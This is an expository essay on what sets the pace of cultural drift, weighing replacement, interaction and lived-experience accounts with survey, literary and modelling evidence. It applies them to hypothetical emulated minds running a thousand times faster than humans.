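# What sets the pace of cultural drift, and whether it carries over to emulated minds running thousands of times faster

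## Cultural drift, its pace, and why fast minds raise the question

Cultural drift is undirected change in the practices that a group shares. Greetings, turns of phrase and ideas of good manners shift through chance in who copies whom and through small copying errors. People usually describe the pace of such change by the century or by the generation, and for human groups the choice of unit makes little practical difference. It would make a large difference for emulated minds, which are working software copies of particular human brains. None exists yet, but suppose that a hundred of them run at 1,000 times human speed for one calendar year, that they talk mostly to one another, and that nobody joins, leaves or dies. One year passes in calendar time, the time on an outside clock, while about a thousand years pass in subjective time, the time as each mind lives it. No newcomer has had to learn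 the group's ways from the beginning. Has the group had one year of cultural change, a thousand years of it, or none?

Cultural change happens at very different speeds. Some new slang catches on within a year, but changes in grammar can take far longer. In *How individuals change language*, Blythe and Croft (2021) collected the documented history of articles (words such as "the" and "a") in 52 languages. They found that a language typically moves from one stage to the next, for instance from having no article to using "that" as one, about once in a thousand years.

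### Drift and other causes of change

A small example shows drift by itself. Ten people live together, and five greet the others with a nod and five with a wave. In each round, everyone picks one of the ten at random, possibly themselves, and copies that person's greeting. Neither greeting has any advantage, but the chance that the split is still five and five after one round is only about one in four, because several people may pick the same person while nobody picks some of the others. The split keeps changing at random until everyone uses the same greeting, which takes a dozen or so rounds on average. Population geneticists call this fixation. After that, nothing changes unless somebody makes a copying error, such as stretching the nod into a slight bow, which introduces a second variant.

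The strength of drift depends heavily on group size. *Unbiased transmission*, a textbook chapter that builds the same model in computer code, follows two traits over 200 rounds. Among 100 individuals, the traits' shares swing widely and one trait sometimes disappears, whereas among 10,000 the swings are much smaller and a trait rarely disappears. The hundred emulated minds would therefore be a small enough group for chance to have a strong effect.

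Under selection, unlike drift, some variants spread because of what they are. If a wave is easier to see across a room, people will copy it more often than they would if they copied group members at random. Selection can also make a culture change more slowly. In Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi attributes the slow change of American hit songs between 1960 and 2010 to producers' and listeners' shared love of the familiar. Drift and selection can act on the same practice at once. Madsen (2012) points out in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* that chance in who copies whom affects every finite group, whether or not some variants are better than others, and that a small enough group can lose even a useful technique through bad luck.

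The ten might also all come to nod because they have started work that keeps their hands full, which is a response to an outside event. Or they might meet and vote for the nod, which is deliberate reform. In either case, an observer who arrives later finds ten people nodding, just as if drift had caused the change.

This makes drift hard to identify from its results. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, showed that a simple model of random drift can explain the relative frequencies of first names, pottery styles and technology patents. Later researchers found that the names that catch on fastest also go out of use fastest, a pattern that random copying does not produce. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, review this dispute, including the argument that several processes other than drift can generate the same distributions.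 A good fit to the drift model is thus fairly weak evidence of drift.

Billiard and Alvergne also use "drift" more narrowly than many writers do, reserving it for chance in who copies whom and treating copying errors as a separate source of change. They do so because errors can push a practice in one direction even when nobody intends it. For example, people cannot see a difference in size of less than about 3 per cent, so their absolute errors are larger when they copy larger objects. In one model based on this, objects tend to shrink over many rounds of copying. The broader sense of cultural drift includes both chance and error, as long as the errors have no such direction.

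Divergence is the growing difference between two groups that began with the same culture, whatever the cause. Drift is one cause, because chance events differ between groups, but it doesn't always produce divergence. If two households of ten each start with five people who nod in greeting and five who wave, drift will eventually make each household unanimous, and half the time both will settle on the same greeting. Groups can also diverge without drift if they adapt to different surroundings or have different people in them from the start. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, trace part of the cultural distance between today's societies to prehistoric differences in how diverse their ancestral populations were. In their theory, those differences left some societies better able to adapt than others. Researchers can therefore treat a measured difference between two groups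 as a measure of drift only after ruling out such other causes.

The term "cultural drift" has been used loosely. According to Billiard and Alvergne, early writers mixed up biased, directional change with the accumulation of unbiased variations, and the geneticists Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman gave cultural drift a mathematical form only in 1981. The term now also has a different meaning, which the economist Robin Hanson uses in *Our Big Oops*: the movement of norms and values away from what is adaptive, meaning what allows a society to sustain itself. Hanson counts random wandering among the causes, but also a predictable slide back towards human nature once selection relaxes, and the work of activists who campaign for large cultural changes. A population geneticist would call the slide directional and the campaigns deliberate. Hanson uses this wider sense in his argument about emulated minds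 and AI in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, so the argument covers more than the copying accidents of the ten greeters.

### Per generation, per encounter or per year lived

The example of the ten greeters measures time in rounds, which could be any length. In *Unbiased transmission*, the whole population dies and is replaced every round, but the chapter notes that a "generation" could equally be a learning episode. Madsen notes that the mathematics is the same whether the same individuals copy one another again or a new set of individuals copies the old set. *Neutral evolution* (2011), a paper on language change, models copying within a single speaker's memory. The speaker remembers a set of utterances, repeats one at random, and overwrites another with the one just produced. The speaker's habits can therefore drift without any births or deaths.

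How long drift takes therefore depends on the length of a round. If a round is a human generation of 25 years, the ten greeters' successors reach unanimity after about three centuries. If it is a day of ordinary greetings, the greeters themselves reach it in less than two weeks. The pace of drift per generation is how much the culture changes each time its membership turns over. The pace per interaction is the change for each encounter between members, and the pace per unit of lived time is the change for each year that a mind lives through, alone or in company.

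Researchers who measure cultural change have run into this problem. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts such as arrowheads and pots with rates of change in animal bodies. Perreault expressed the main results in calendar time, partly because "the generation time for cultural evolution is unclear", and assumed 20 years where the analysis required a generation. Measured this way, culture changed faster than biology. Leroi and colleagues later found that songs, novels, medical articles and cars change about as fast as finches, moths and other short-lived animals. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the right comparison is with a species that has a human generation time. Leroi replies that a song has "offspring" too, in the songs it inspires, and that about a year is a reasonable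 generation for it. Both accept that culture outpaces human biology, and much of their remaining disagreement is about which generation time to use for culture.

Perreault's data also show that the measured pace of change falls as the interval gets longer, because reversals cancel out and many traits stay within limits. The typical dimension of an artefact changed by about 2 per cent over one year and about 42 per cent over a thousand years, roughly twenty times as much change over a thousand times the interval. These figures combine drift with selection and all other influences. Still, they suggest that even if subjective time is the right clock for the hundred emulated minds, their change over a thousand subjective years may be much less than a thousand times their change over one.

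Ordinary human life gives little help in choosing between the clocks, because they all run together. Over 25 years in an ordinary town, each resident who stays experiences 25 years of life and has tens of thousands of conversations, while many older residents die and children grow up to replace them. Over 50 years, these quantities roughly double. If the town's speech has changed twice as much after 50 years as after 25, that fits change per generation, per conversation and per year lived equally well. Billiard and Alvergne observe that encounters generally happen much faster than births and deaths, and they ask modellers to state the relative time scales of individual experience, social contact and population turnover. But even a large ratio of encounters to births and deaths does not separate the causes if it is about the same in every town.

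Comparing people of different ages does not solve the problem either. A person of 70 was born earlier than a person of 30, but has also lived longer and talked to more people. Linguists often record older and younger speakers at the same date and treat the difference between them as change in progress, as Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*. This method works only if adults keep the speech habits of their youth, which is close to assuming that change comes with new generations. Archaeologists have even less evidence. Most deposits build up over long periods, as Madsen stresses, so the finds mix the work of many makers and rarely show whether any one of them changed. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*, a recent study of word meanings, treats the link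 between change in an individual and change in the collective language as an open question. Better evidence has to come from unusual groups, such as Antarctic crews whose membership is fixed for the winter, or the few families who settled Pitcairn Island.

### Emulated minds and the three views

Emulated minds, also called uploads or ems, would make the clocks diverge much more. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They called the technology theoretical, and it still is. Three properties of such a mind matter for cultural change. It would not age or die by default, since its keepers could store backups and move it to new hardware. They could also copy it exactly, memories and habits included, although Sandberg and Bostrom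 note that noise or chaotic dynamics may lead two emulations to behave differently afterwards. Its speed would be adjustable within hardware limits. The speed-up factor is subjective time divided by calendar time, so a mind with a factor of 1,000 lives about a thousand years in one calendar year. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people who want to match the speed of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely in the long run, either by gradual replacement or by scanning.

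Linguists have argued about a human version of the puzzle for at least a century. In Blythe and Croft's account of the debate, one side attributes language change to children, who infer a slightly different grammar from the one their parents use. The other side attributes it to speakers of any age, who gradually adjust their usage throughout their lives. Linguists who hold the second view can leave open whether this adjustment depends on the number of conversations or on the years lived when they study humans, but the question has to be answered for emulated minds. This leaves three views about what sets the pace.

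On the replacement view, culture changes mainly as people shaped by earlier conditions leave and newcomers take their places. Nobody leaves or joins the group of a hundred emulated minds, so its culture should hardly have changed.

On the interaction view, culture changes mainly through repeated encounters, each of which alters the participants a little. The amount of drift therefore depends mainly on how many encounters the hundred minds have in their calendar year. If they talk as often per subjective day as people do, they have about a thousand years' worth.

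On the experience view, culture changes mainly because each mind changes as it lives through more time, fitting new material to what it already believes. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) models cultural learning in much the same way. On this view, the hundred should have had about a thousand years of change, even if they mostly worked alone.

None of these views gives the answer "one year". That answer becomes plausible if most change is a response to outside events, because news from the slower world would still reach the group at calendar pace. Speeding up a group would not by itself show whether the interaction view or the experience view is right, because a group that keeps its usual habits of conversation multiplies its encounters and its lived years by the same factor. The two views predict different amounts of drift only when lived time and contact grow at different rates,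 as they would for an emulated mind that spends a subjective century alone.

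## The replacement view: culture changes as people are replaced

The replacement view assumes that most people form their basic attitudes by early adulthood and keep them. Average opinion then changes as new cohorts replace old ones, even if no adult ever revises a belief. A cohort is the set of people who were born, or admitted to a group, in the same period. Sociologists call this process cohort replacement.

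The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the classic statement of this view in *The Problem of Generations*, where he asked what social life would be like if one generation lived for ever and no other followed it. Mannheim thought that such a society would lack people who meet the inherited culture for the first time and can therefore drop parts of it that their elders keep. In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder made the cohort a basic unit for studying social change. Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) asked whether the current year or a person's date of birth is more useful for predicting that person's attitude, as Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) recount in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*. In American survey data, most beliefs stayed fairly stable within each cohort, which favours the date of birth.

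The replacement view allows adults' answers to vary over time. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) distinguishes two models of how a person answers the same question each year. Under active updating, each answer is the previous answer plus whatever has influenced the person since, so each shift becomes the starting point for the next. Under settled dispositions, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary influence, so a person's answers may vary from year to year but keep returning to the baseline.

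The two models' predictions are hard to tell apart over a few years but very different over a thousand. If the yearly influences are random and equally strong in both models, an updating person's typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, so it is about 32 times as large after a thousand years as after one. A settled person's typical distance is no larger after a thousand years than after one.

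### Splitting a trend into turnover and within-person change

A trend in average opinion does not show whether people changed their minds or were replaced by people with different opinions. Researchers can find out exactly if they can follow individuals. Beheim and Baldini (2012), in *Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change*, start from the Price equation, a rule from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a trait's average into separate parts. A group's average can change only if people join and bring their practices in, people leave and take theirs out, or people who stay change theirs.

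Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, use a short version with three parts. The effect of newcomers is their number, as a share of the original group, multiplied by the difference between their average and the group's old average. The effect of leavers is calculated in the same way, with the sign reversed. The effect of stayers is their share of the original group multiplied by their average change. If the group stays the same size, the three effects add up to the total change. (If it grows or shrinks, they add up to the total change multiplied by the group's growth ratio.)

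In a hypothetical group of ten people who live together, five nod in greeting and five wave. Over some years, one person who nods and three who wave die, and four newcomers arrive, all of whom nod. Of the six who stay, the two who waved switch to nodding, and one of the four who nodded switches to waving. Nine of the ten now nod.

| Part | Calculation | Effect on the share who nod |
|---|---|---|
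| Newcomers | 0.4 × (1.00 − 0.50) | +0.20 |
| Leavers | −0.4 × (0.25 − 0.50) | +0.10 |
| Stayers | 0.6 × (1 ÷ 6) | +0.10 |
| Total | from 0.50 to 0.90 | +0.40 |

Turnover therefore accounts for three quarters of the change. But three of the six stayers changed their greeting, and the calculation counts only a net gain of one because two of the switches cancelled out. This is a serious limitation for studying drift, which has no direction. If a hundred minds each drifted independently, the stayers' term would usually be small even though every one of them had changed a great deal.

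The calculation also shows that turnover changes a culture only when the leavers or the newcomers differ from the group's average. If both had been evenly split between nodding and waving, turnover would have had no effect, however many people came and went. In a small group the leavers will often differ from the average by chance, and then turnover produces drift. In a large society the differences usually come from the conditions in which the newcomers grew up. The replacement view explains how a change in those conditions spreads through a population, but not why the conditions changed.

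A trend can be flat because strong changes in opposite directions cancel out. Beheim and Baldini simulated an island population in which followers of an invented creed, Snoobism, had more children and lower death rates than everyone else. The creed's share of the population stayed near 20 to 25 per cent for about a century, because many more people abandoned it than adopted it.

Most opinion surveys question a new sample each time, so researchers can follow cohorts but not individuals. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) adapted older methods for comparing populations to work with this kind of data, and applied them to American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both turnover and individual change moved the country away from traditional attitudes. Turnover contributed steadily, while the contribution of individual change varied erratically between surveys.

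Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, applies the cohort version of the calculation to American support for laws against interracial marriage. Turnover is the change in the average that comes from cohorts gaining or losing population share. Within-cohort change is the change that would occur if the shares stayed fixed and only each cohort's average moved. A small third part covers the combination of the two. Support fell from 36.7 per cent in the early 1970s to 16.4 per cent in the early 1990s. Summed over Keskintürk's five-year steps, turnover accounts for about 11.4 points of this fall and within-cohort change for about 9.1. The mix varied a great deal between steps, with turnover accounting for nearly all the change in one and within-cohort change for most of it in another.

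To use this method, Keskintürk has to assume that death and survey participation don't depend on the opinion in question, because a cohort's average can move without anybody changing, for instance if its more traditional members die earlier. Within-cohort change also combines the effect of age, meaning what happens to people as they live longer, with the period effect, meaning the effect of news or events that reach people of all ages at about the same time. Statistics alone cannot fully separate age, period and cohort, because a person's age and the current year determine the year of birth. A large within-cohort component therefore counts against the replacement view but doesn't show which of its rivals is right.

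### What happens when researchers interview the same adults again

Panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions several times, give a more direct test. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 items on subjects such as politics, race, religion and social life from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The data came from three panels between 2006 and 2014, each interviewed three times over four years.

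Their test compares how well the first and second interviews predict the third. Each should get half the weight in the prediction if people have settled baselines, but the second should get more if people make lasting changes, because it is more up to date. They found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 items, about 40 per cent. For most of the rest, the weight on the second interview was only slightly above a half.

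One example shows how little lasting change this implies. Of 2,259 people asked three times whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or errors, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people are less than 1 per cent of the sample, even though this item showed more updating than three quarters of the others.

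Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then analysed the same items with a method that uses all three answers rather than only predicting the last. They treated each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. A gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so finding it on this list suggests the method can detect lasting change.

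The age pattern only partly fits the theory. Kiley and Vaisey found clear age differences in updating on only 22 items. On most of these, younger adults changed more, and on some, such as political ideology, lasting change disappeared after age 30. On eight items, however, older people changed more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not seriously consider until they are older. This suggests that some attitudes look settled because people have not yet had a reason to revisit them.

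Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their test also misses any shift that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount, because it measures only changes in people's positions relative to one another. This matters for marijuana legalisation, where they attribute the recent change in American opinion mainly to cohort replacement. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) reports that support rose from roughly 35 per cent in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent in less than ten years. In a group of 100 adults with 35 in favour, about ten would die in a decade and about eighteen young people would come of age. Even if all the dead were opponents and all the newcomers supporters, only 53 of the 108 adults, or 49 per cent, would be in favour. Turnover alone is too slow to explain the rise, so many adults must have changed their minds.

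Keskintürk and colleagues tried to work out how people changed their minds about marijuana. Average change in a panel survey is the product of three quantities: the proportion of people who changed, how far they moved, and how one-sided the movement was. The researchers simulated a million possible histories of opinion and kept the 911 that best matched the survey answers. In most of these, opinion moved largely towards legalisation, but the histories differed on whether many people shifted slightly or a few changed completely. When the researchers simulated data in which they knew who had changed, they could correctly identify only 43 per cent of those people. Panel data could therefore look much the same whether daily conversation gradually shifted many people's views or a few people changed theirs dramatically.

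The length of the panels matters too. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running studies from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits, and found strong evidence that individuals change lastingly over their lives, partly depending on what has happened to them before. The changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later analysis of 609 items from seven surveys, similarly found that within-person change is common but generally small. It attributes much of the earlier disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much.

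This largely reconciles the panel studies, but it doesn't settle the question of pace. Both studies compare a person's change with the differences between people. Those differences can be large while the whole group moves slowly in one direction, as siblings can keep their differences in height while they all grow. A small shift that everyone shares may matter more to a group's culture than a large shift in a few individuals.

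### Novelists and scientists

Surveys rarely follow anyone for more than a few decades, but books let researchers study whole careers. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. A program sorted the vocabulary into topics, which cover styles and genres as well as subjects, and measured how prominent each topic was in each book. The researchers then compared how well an author's year of birth and a book's year of publication explained the trends. Year of birth accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation that time could explain. Authors did change during their careers, but the pace of change declined steeply with age.

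The figure of 54.7 per cent is an average over very different topics. In Underwood and colleagues' supplementary tables, writing about war, mostly the Second World War, has a share of 5 per cent, meaning that it depended almost entirely on when the book came out. Writing about horse-drawn transport has a share of 94 per cent, so it depended almost entirely on when the author was born. Even for the topic with the strongest trend, time explains less than a quarter of the difference between individual books.

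Sobchuk and Beheim applied the three-part calculation to 23,162 works published in an overlapping period, 1850 to 1940. Across 200 topics, newcomers accounted for 38.4 per cent of the combined effects, departures for 18.5 per cent and changes within careers for 43 per cent. Turnover therefore accounted for about 57 per cent, close to Underwood and colleagues' figure. This may be an underestimate, because the calculation left out authors whose books all fell within a single five-year period, and such authors can contribute only by arriving and leaving.

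Newcomers mattered about twice as much as departures, and Sobchuk and Beheim traced this to the timing of careers. Most authors start publishing at similar ages but stop at very different ages, so a cohort arrives more or less together and leaves over decades. When the researchers simulated careers of equal length, the two effects became equal. They conclude that literature changes mainly through the arrival of new authors. A group of minds that don't die could therefore still change through partial replacement if it kept admitting newcomers.

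The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), whose title refers to Planck. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields without such a death. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while other researchers published about 8 per cent more. Papers by these outsiders drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to become highly cited.

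The result partly supports the replacement view, since a death changed the direction of a field. But the outsiders were often already established scientists, and many could have entered the field earlier. The authors think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge the leader's position. If so, the death mattered because it removed an obstacle, and a retirement or a loss of influence might have done the same.

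Other cases contradict Planck. Sobchuk and Beheim cite a study which found that plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, won wide acceptance without a change of generation. Older scientists adopted it more eagerly than younger ones, perhaps because they had secure jobs. In an earlier study of the board game Go, Beheim found that a popular opening move spread almost entirely because players changed their own habits. Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that feedback explains the contrast with fiction. A Go player who uses a bad opening loses games, whereas a novelist can ignore poor reviews for decades. If they are right, the importance of replacement depends on how quickly people discover that their methods have stopped working, as well as on how settled they become.

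### Outside events

Some of the cultural change that the replacement view doesn't explain follows events. In the General Social Survey panels, the item with the most lasting change was confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch. Kiley and Vaisey found strong evidence of lasting change in this item only in the 2008–2012 panel, in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second interviews. The wording of the question stayed the same, but it now referred to different people. In fiction, Sobchuk and Beheim found that writing about war surged between 1915 and 1920, mostly because established authors turned to the subject. By contrast, stories of the American frontier rose and fell largely with one generation of writers, among them Jack London.

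Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found similar cases outside the United States. Confidence in the courts changed in Argentina around the time of the trials of the country's former military rulers, and confidence in the armed forces changed in Japan while the government was restructuring them. In both countries, the views of people of different ages changed together.

Period effects like these are evidence that outside events, which happen in calendar time, partly set the pace of cultural drift. For an emulated mind running 1,000 times faster, a four-year presidential term lasts 4,000 subjective years.

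Period effects can also come from within a society, since the term covers any change that affects people of different ages at about the same time. Attitudes to homosexuality are the best-documented example of fast change among adults. All six gay-rights items that Kiley and Vaisey examined showed lasting individual change. During the period, Democratic leaders and some Republicans came out in favour of gay marriage, and Kiley and Vaisey think the issue's prominence led more people than usual to reconsider. Campaigners, politicians, friends and relatives all belonged to the society whose opinion was changing. An argument that starts and spreads among emulated minds would move at their speed, while a foreign war that reaches an emulated novelist would still unfold at the speed of the outside world.

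Replacement accounted for much of the change even in the acceptability of homosexuality, the item that changed most consistently across the eight countries that Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared. In the United States, a model that used only people's birth cohorts captured about two thirds of the variation that a fuller model could explain. In Sweden, differences between cohorts and change within them mattered about equally. Adults changed their minds quickly compared with other topics, and each new cohort also started out more accepting than the last.

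### Why hard-to-discuss topics change more by replacement

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey studied why some beliefs change mainly through replacement and others do not. They used answers to 56 items from the World Values Survey, which has asked similar questions in many countries since 1981. The answers came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States.

For each item in each country, they compared two statistical models. One predicts an answer from birth cohort alone. The other also allows each cohort's average to rise or fall steadily over time. They divided the variation explained by the first model by the variation explained by the second, and called the result tau. A value near 1 means that allowing cohorts to change explains almost no additional variation, as expected if change came through replacement. A value near 0 means that cohorts barely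 differ and have moved together.

They also asked 802 people in the eight countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked near the top in most countries. Harder topics did not change more or less than easy ones overall, but they had higher tau. A rise of one standard deviation in difficulty, a typical gap between topics, went with an increase in tau of 0.158 in Mexico and 0.147 in Sweden. They describe the effect as modest. Most of the items had also changed little in forty years, so for many of them tau describes how a small change divides up.

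Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey offer two explanations and say they cannot tell which is right. One is that people hold on to their beliefs about difficult topics because those topics are central to their view of the world. The other is that people talk about such topics less, so they learn less about what others think and have fewer occasions to reconsider. The second explanation would complicate the replacement view, because it would mean that many adults can update their beliefs and that replacement dominates partly because they don't discuss these topics enough to do so.

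Other findings allow a rough test of the two explanations. Abortion fits the first better. Americans have argued about it in public for decades, so they have been exposed to other opinions, yet Kiley and Vaisey found that people report their views on it consistently and that most of these views are settled by early adulthood. Gay rights fit the second better. The subject was also sensitive for many people, but adults revised their views once public discussion increased and prominent people changed sides. This should not have happened if beliefs about sensitive subjects were simply too central to revise.

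The two cases also differ in what people heard. Americans kept hearing much the same positions on abortion from much the same people, while political leaders changed their positions on gay rights. So what people hear may matter more than how often they hear it, and a thousand conversations that repeat a familiar disagreement might change opinions less than one surprising conversation.

Some of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. The items that changed most within cohorts were mainly about child-rearing and confidence in institutions. An institution can change, and people of all ages may then revise their opinion of it, as they did with the Argentine courts. Questions about whether suicide or euthanasia is ever justified don't concern something that changes in this way. If easy topics more often concern things that change, they will show more within-cohort change even if people hold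 all their beliefs equally firmly and discuss them equally often.

The available data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, partly because the 802 raters judged how hard a topic is to discuss, not how often people discuss it. A better test would hold the topic constant and vary the amount of conversation. For now, the finding only weakly supports the interaction view.

### A group that nobody joins or leaves

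In a closed group, where the members stay the same throughout, the terms for births, deaths, arrivals and departures in Beheim and Baldini's equation are all zero. The change in the group's average then equals the average change within its members. This is true whichever view is correct, but on the replacement view, a closed group lacks the main source of cultural change.

The strict version of the view therefore predicts hardly any lasting change for the hundred emulated minds, if they are scans of adults with settled dispositions and copying and deletion don't count as turnover. Moods, fashions and disputes would come and go, but each mind would return to its baseline. Two such groups that began with the same culture would hardly diverge. Their grammar would also change little if, as some linguists think, children are the main source of grammatical change.

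The evidence supports a weaker version of the replacement view. Adults change a little on most topics and a lot on a few. Change within individuals accounts for over 40 per cent of the measured change in fiction and a substantial part of the change in several surveys. A closed group would therefore lose perhaps half of its usual sources of change, rather than nearly all of them.

"Settled" also means something different for a mind that lives a thousand years than it does for a human. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most items less than 1 per cent of adults make a lasting change in any two-year period. Suppose the rate is exactly 1 per cent and stays constant. About a quarter of people would then change their view on a given question during sixty years of adult life, few enough for cohort replacement to dominate most trends. A mind that lived for a thousand years at the same rate would change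 its view on that question about five times.

The true number could be much lower. Some of the lasting changes in the panels were responses to elections, recessions and public campaigns, which a fast group would experience far less often in subjective time. The pace of change in novelists' work also fell steeply as they aged. But the number could be higher, since the panels cannot detect small shifts that everyone shares. Nobody has followed a person through more than about eighty years of adult life, so the surveys cannot show whether a settled disposition would last two hundred years or a thousand.

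## The interaction view: culture changes encounter by encounter

In a closed group, culture changes only when the members change, and on the interaction view they change mostly through their encounters with each other. Each encounter has a small effect, and the speed at which these effects add up depends on how often people meet, how much each meeting changes them, and how far chance effects cancel out across the group. Population geneticists worked out most of the mathematics needed to describe this process for genes, starting in the 1930s, and linguists and physicists later adapted it to speech.

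### Copying all at once and copying one at a time

The ten people who greet each other with a nod or a wave follow the Wright-Fisher model, in which everybody copies at the same moment. In the Moran model, only one randomly chosen person copies at each step, which is closer to how habits spread in daily life. Ten people split evenly between nodding and waving need about 65 of these steps to become unanimous. Under the Wright-Fisher model they need to copy about twice as many times, in a dozen or so rounds of ten. The Moran group settles sooner because chance decides which greeting disappears as well as which one spreads. The pace of drift differs between the two models only by a constant factor, but the choice of model matters more for some other measurements. Evans and Giometto (2011), in *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, found that a published formula for the turnover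 of popularity charts is roughly right for the Wright-Fisher model and fails for the Moran model.

They also share a result used in the later calculations. If there is no innovation and no variant has an advantage, a variant's expected share stays the same from one step to the next. The group must eventually become unanimous, so a variant's chance of winning equals its starting share, and a greeting that one person in ten uses at the start has a one in ten chance of becoming the whole group's greeting.

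Linguists still commonly use the Wright-Fisher model. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) groups it with the voter model, in which people copy only their neighbours in a social network, because in both models the chance of adopting a variant equals its share among the people one can copy.

### From people to memories

In these models a person has one variant at a time, but real speakers often use several. *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, by Baxter, Blythe and colleagues, therefore gives each speaker a memory of how often each variant occurs. When two speakers meet, each produces a few utterances, choosing variants at random in proportion to their frequency in memory. Each then adds the conversation to memory with a small weight, and may give the other person's speech more or less weight than their own. A short conversation is a small sample, so the variants in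 it rarely match the speakers' habits exactly, and those habits shift slightly towards whatever the sample contained.

The mathematics is almost the same as for genes in a population. Baxter and colleagues found that a group's speech settles in two stages. The speakers first come to share a mixture of variants, which can last a long time before a rare run of chance eliminates one of the variants. An isolated speaker stops converging with other people, but their habits can still drift as long as they keep talking.

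Blythe and Croft use a simpler rule. Each of N people uses a new variant, the innovation, in a share x of the relevant situations, and the established convention in the rest. Each person has encounters at a rate R. In an encounter, the person observes one other member and replaces a fraction ε of their stored experience with a record of what they perceived:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + ετ

Here x′ is the new share, and τ is 1 if the person perceived the innovation and 0 if they perceived the convention. Suppose ε is 0.01 and somebody waves in 30 per cent of greetings and nods in the rest. Seeing a wave raises the share to 30.7 per cent, and seeing a nod lowers it to 29.7 per cent. If the rest of the group also waves 30 per cent of the time, these changes balance on average, but in any particular week the person will see a few more waves or nods than average.

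The remaining symbol, η, is the innovation rate, the probability that a person who encounters the convention records the innovation instead, for example by mishearing a word.

### Deriving the pace of drift

Under this rule, each encounter leaves a fraction 1 − ε of older experience in place, so an item's influence lasts 1/ε encounters on average. At R encounters a day, the memory lifetime is 1/(Rε) days.

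The time to fixation takes a little more work. One encounter moves a person's share by ε(τ − x). If the members already have similar habits and X is the group's average, the expected square of this step is about ε²X(1 − X). Now let all N people have one encounter each. Their random steps partly cancel out, and the expected square of the movement in the group's average is ε²X(1 − X)/N. The corresponding figure for one round of the Wright-Fisher model is X(1 − X)/N, and that model needs a number of rounds of order N to reach fixation. Drift here is slower by a factor of 1/ε², so each person needs about N/ε² encounters, which take a time of order

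N/(Rε²)

"Of order" means the figure is correct only up to a constant factor. For an innovation that begins with one person and is eventually adopted by everyone, Blythe and Croft's fuller calculation gives a mean twice as large.

New conventions also have to arise in the first place. The group as a whole produces innovations at the rate NRη. Each begins as a fraction ε of one person's experience, which is a share of ε/N of the group's. If the innovation has no advantage, that share is also its chance of winning. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which successful innovations arise:

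NRη × ε/N = Rεη

Group size cancels out because a larger group produces more innovations, but each is proportionally less likely to succeed. Since Rε is one divided by the memory lifetime, the formula means that each piece of stored experience is replaced once per memory lifetime, and each replacement has a probability η of bringing in something new. The formula holds only while innovations are rare enough for one to finish spreading before the next successful one starts, and otherwise several variants coexist.

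### A crew and a village at human speed

Suppose each person has 50 relevant encounters a day and ε is 0.01. The memory lifetime is then 1/(50 × 0.01), or 2 days. For a crew of six, the fixation time is 6/(50 × 0.0001), or 1,200 days (about 3.3 years). For a village of 200, it is about 110 years. These values are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on ε.

| Each encounter replaces | Memory lifetime | Fixation, crew of six | Fixation, village of 200 |
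|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of experience | 5 hours | 12 days | 1.1 years |
| 1 per cent | 2 days | 3.3 years | 110 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 20 days | 330 years | 11,000 years |
| Everything, once per 25 years | 25 years | 150 years | 5,000 years |

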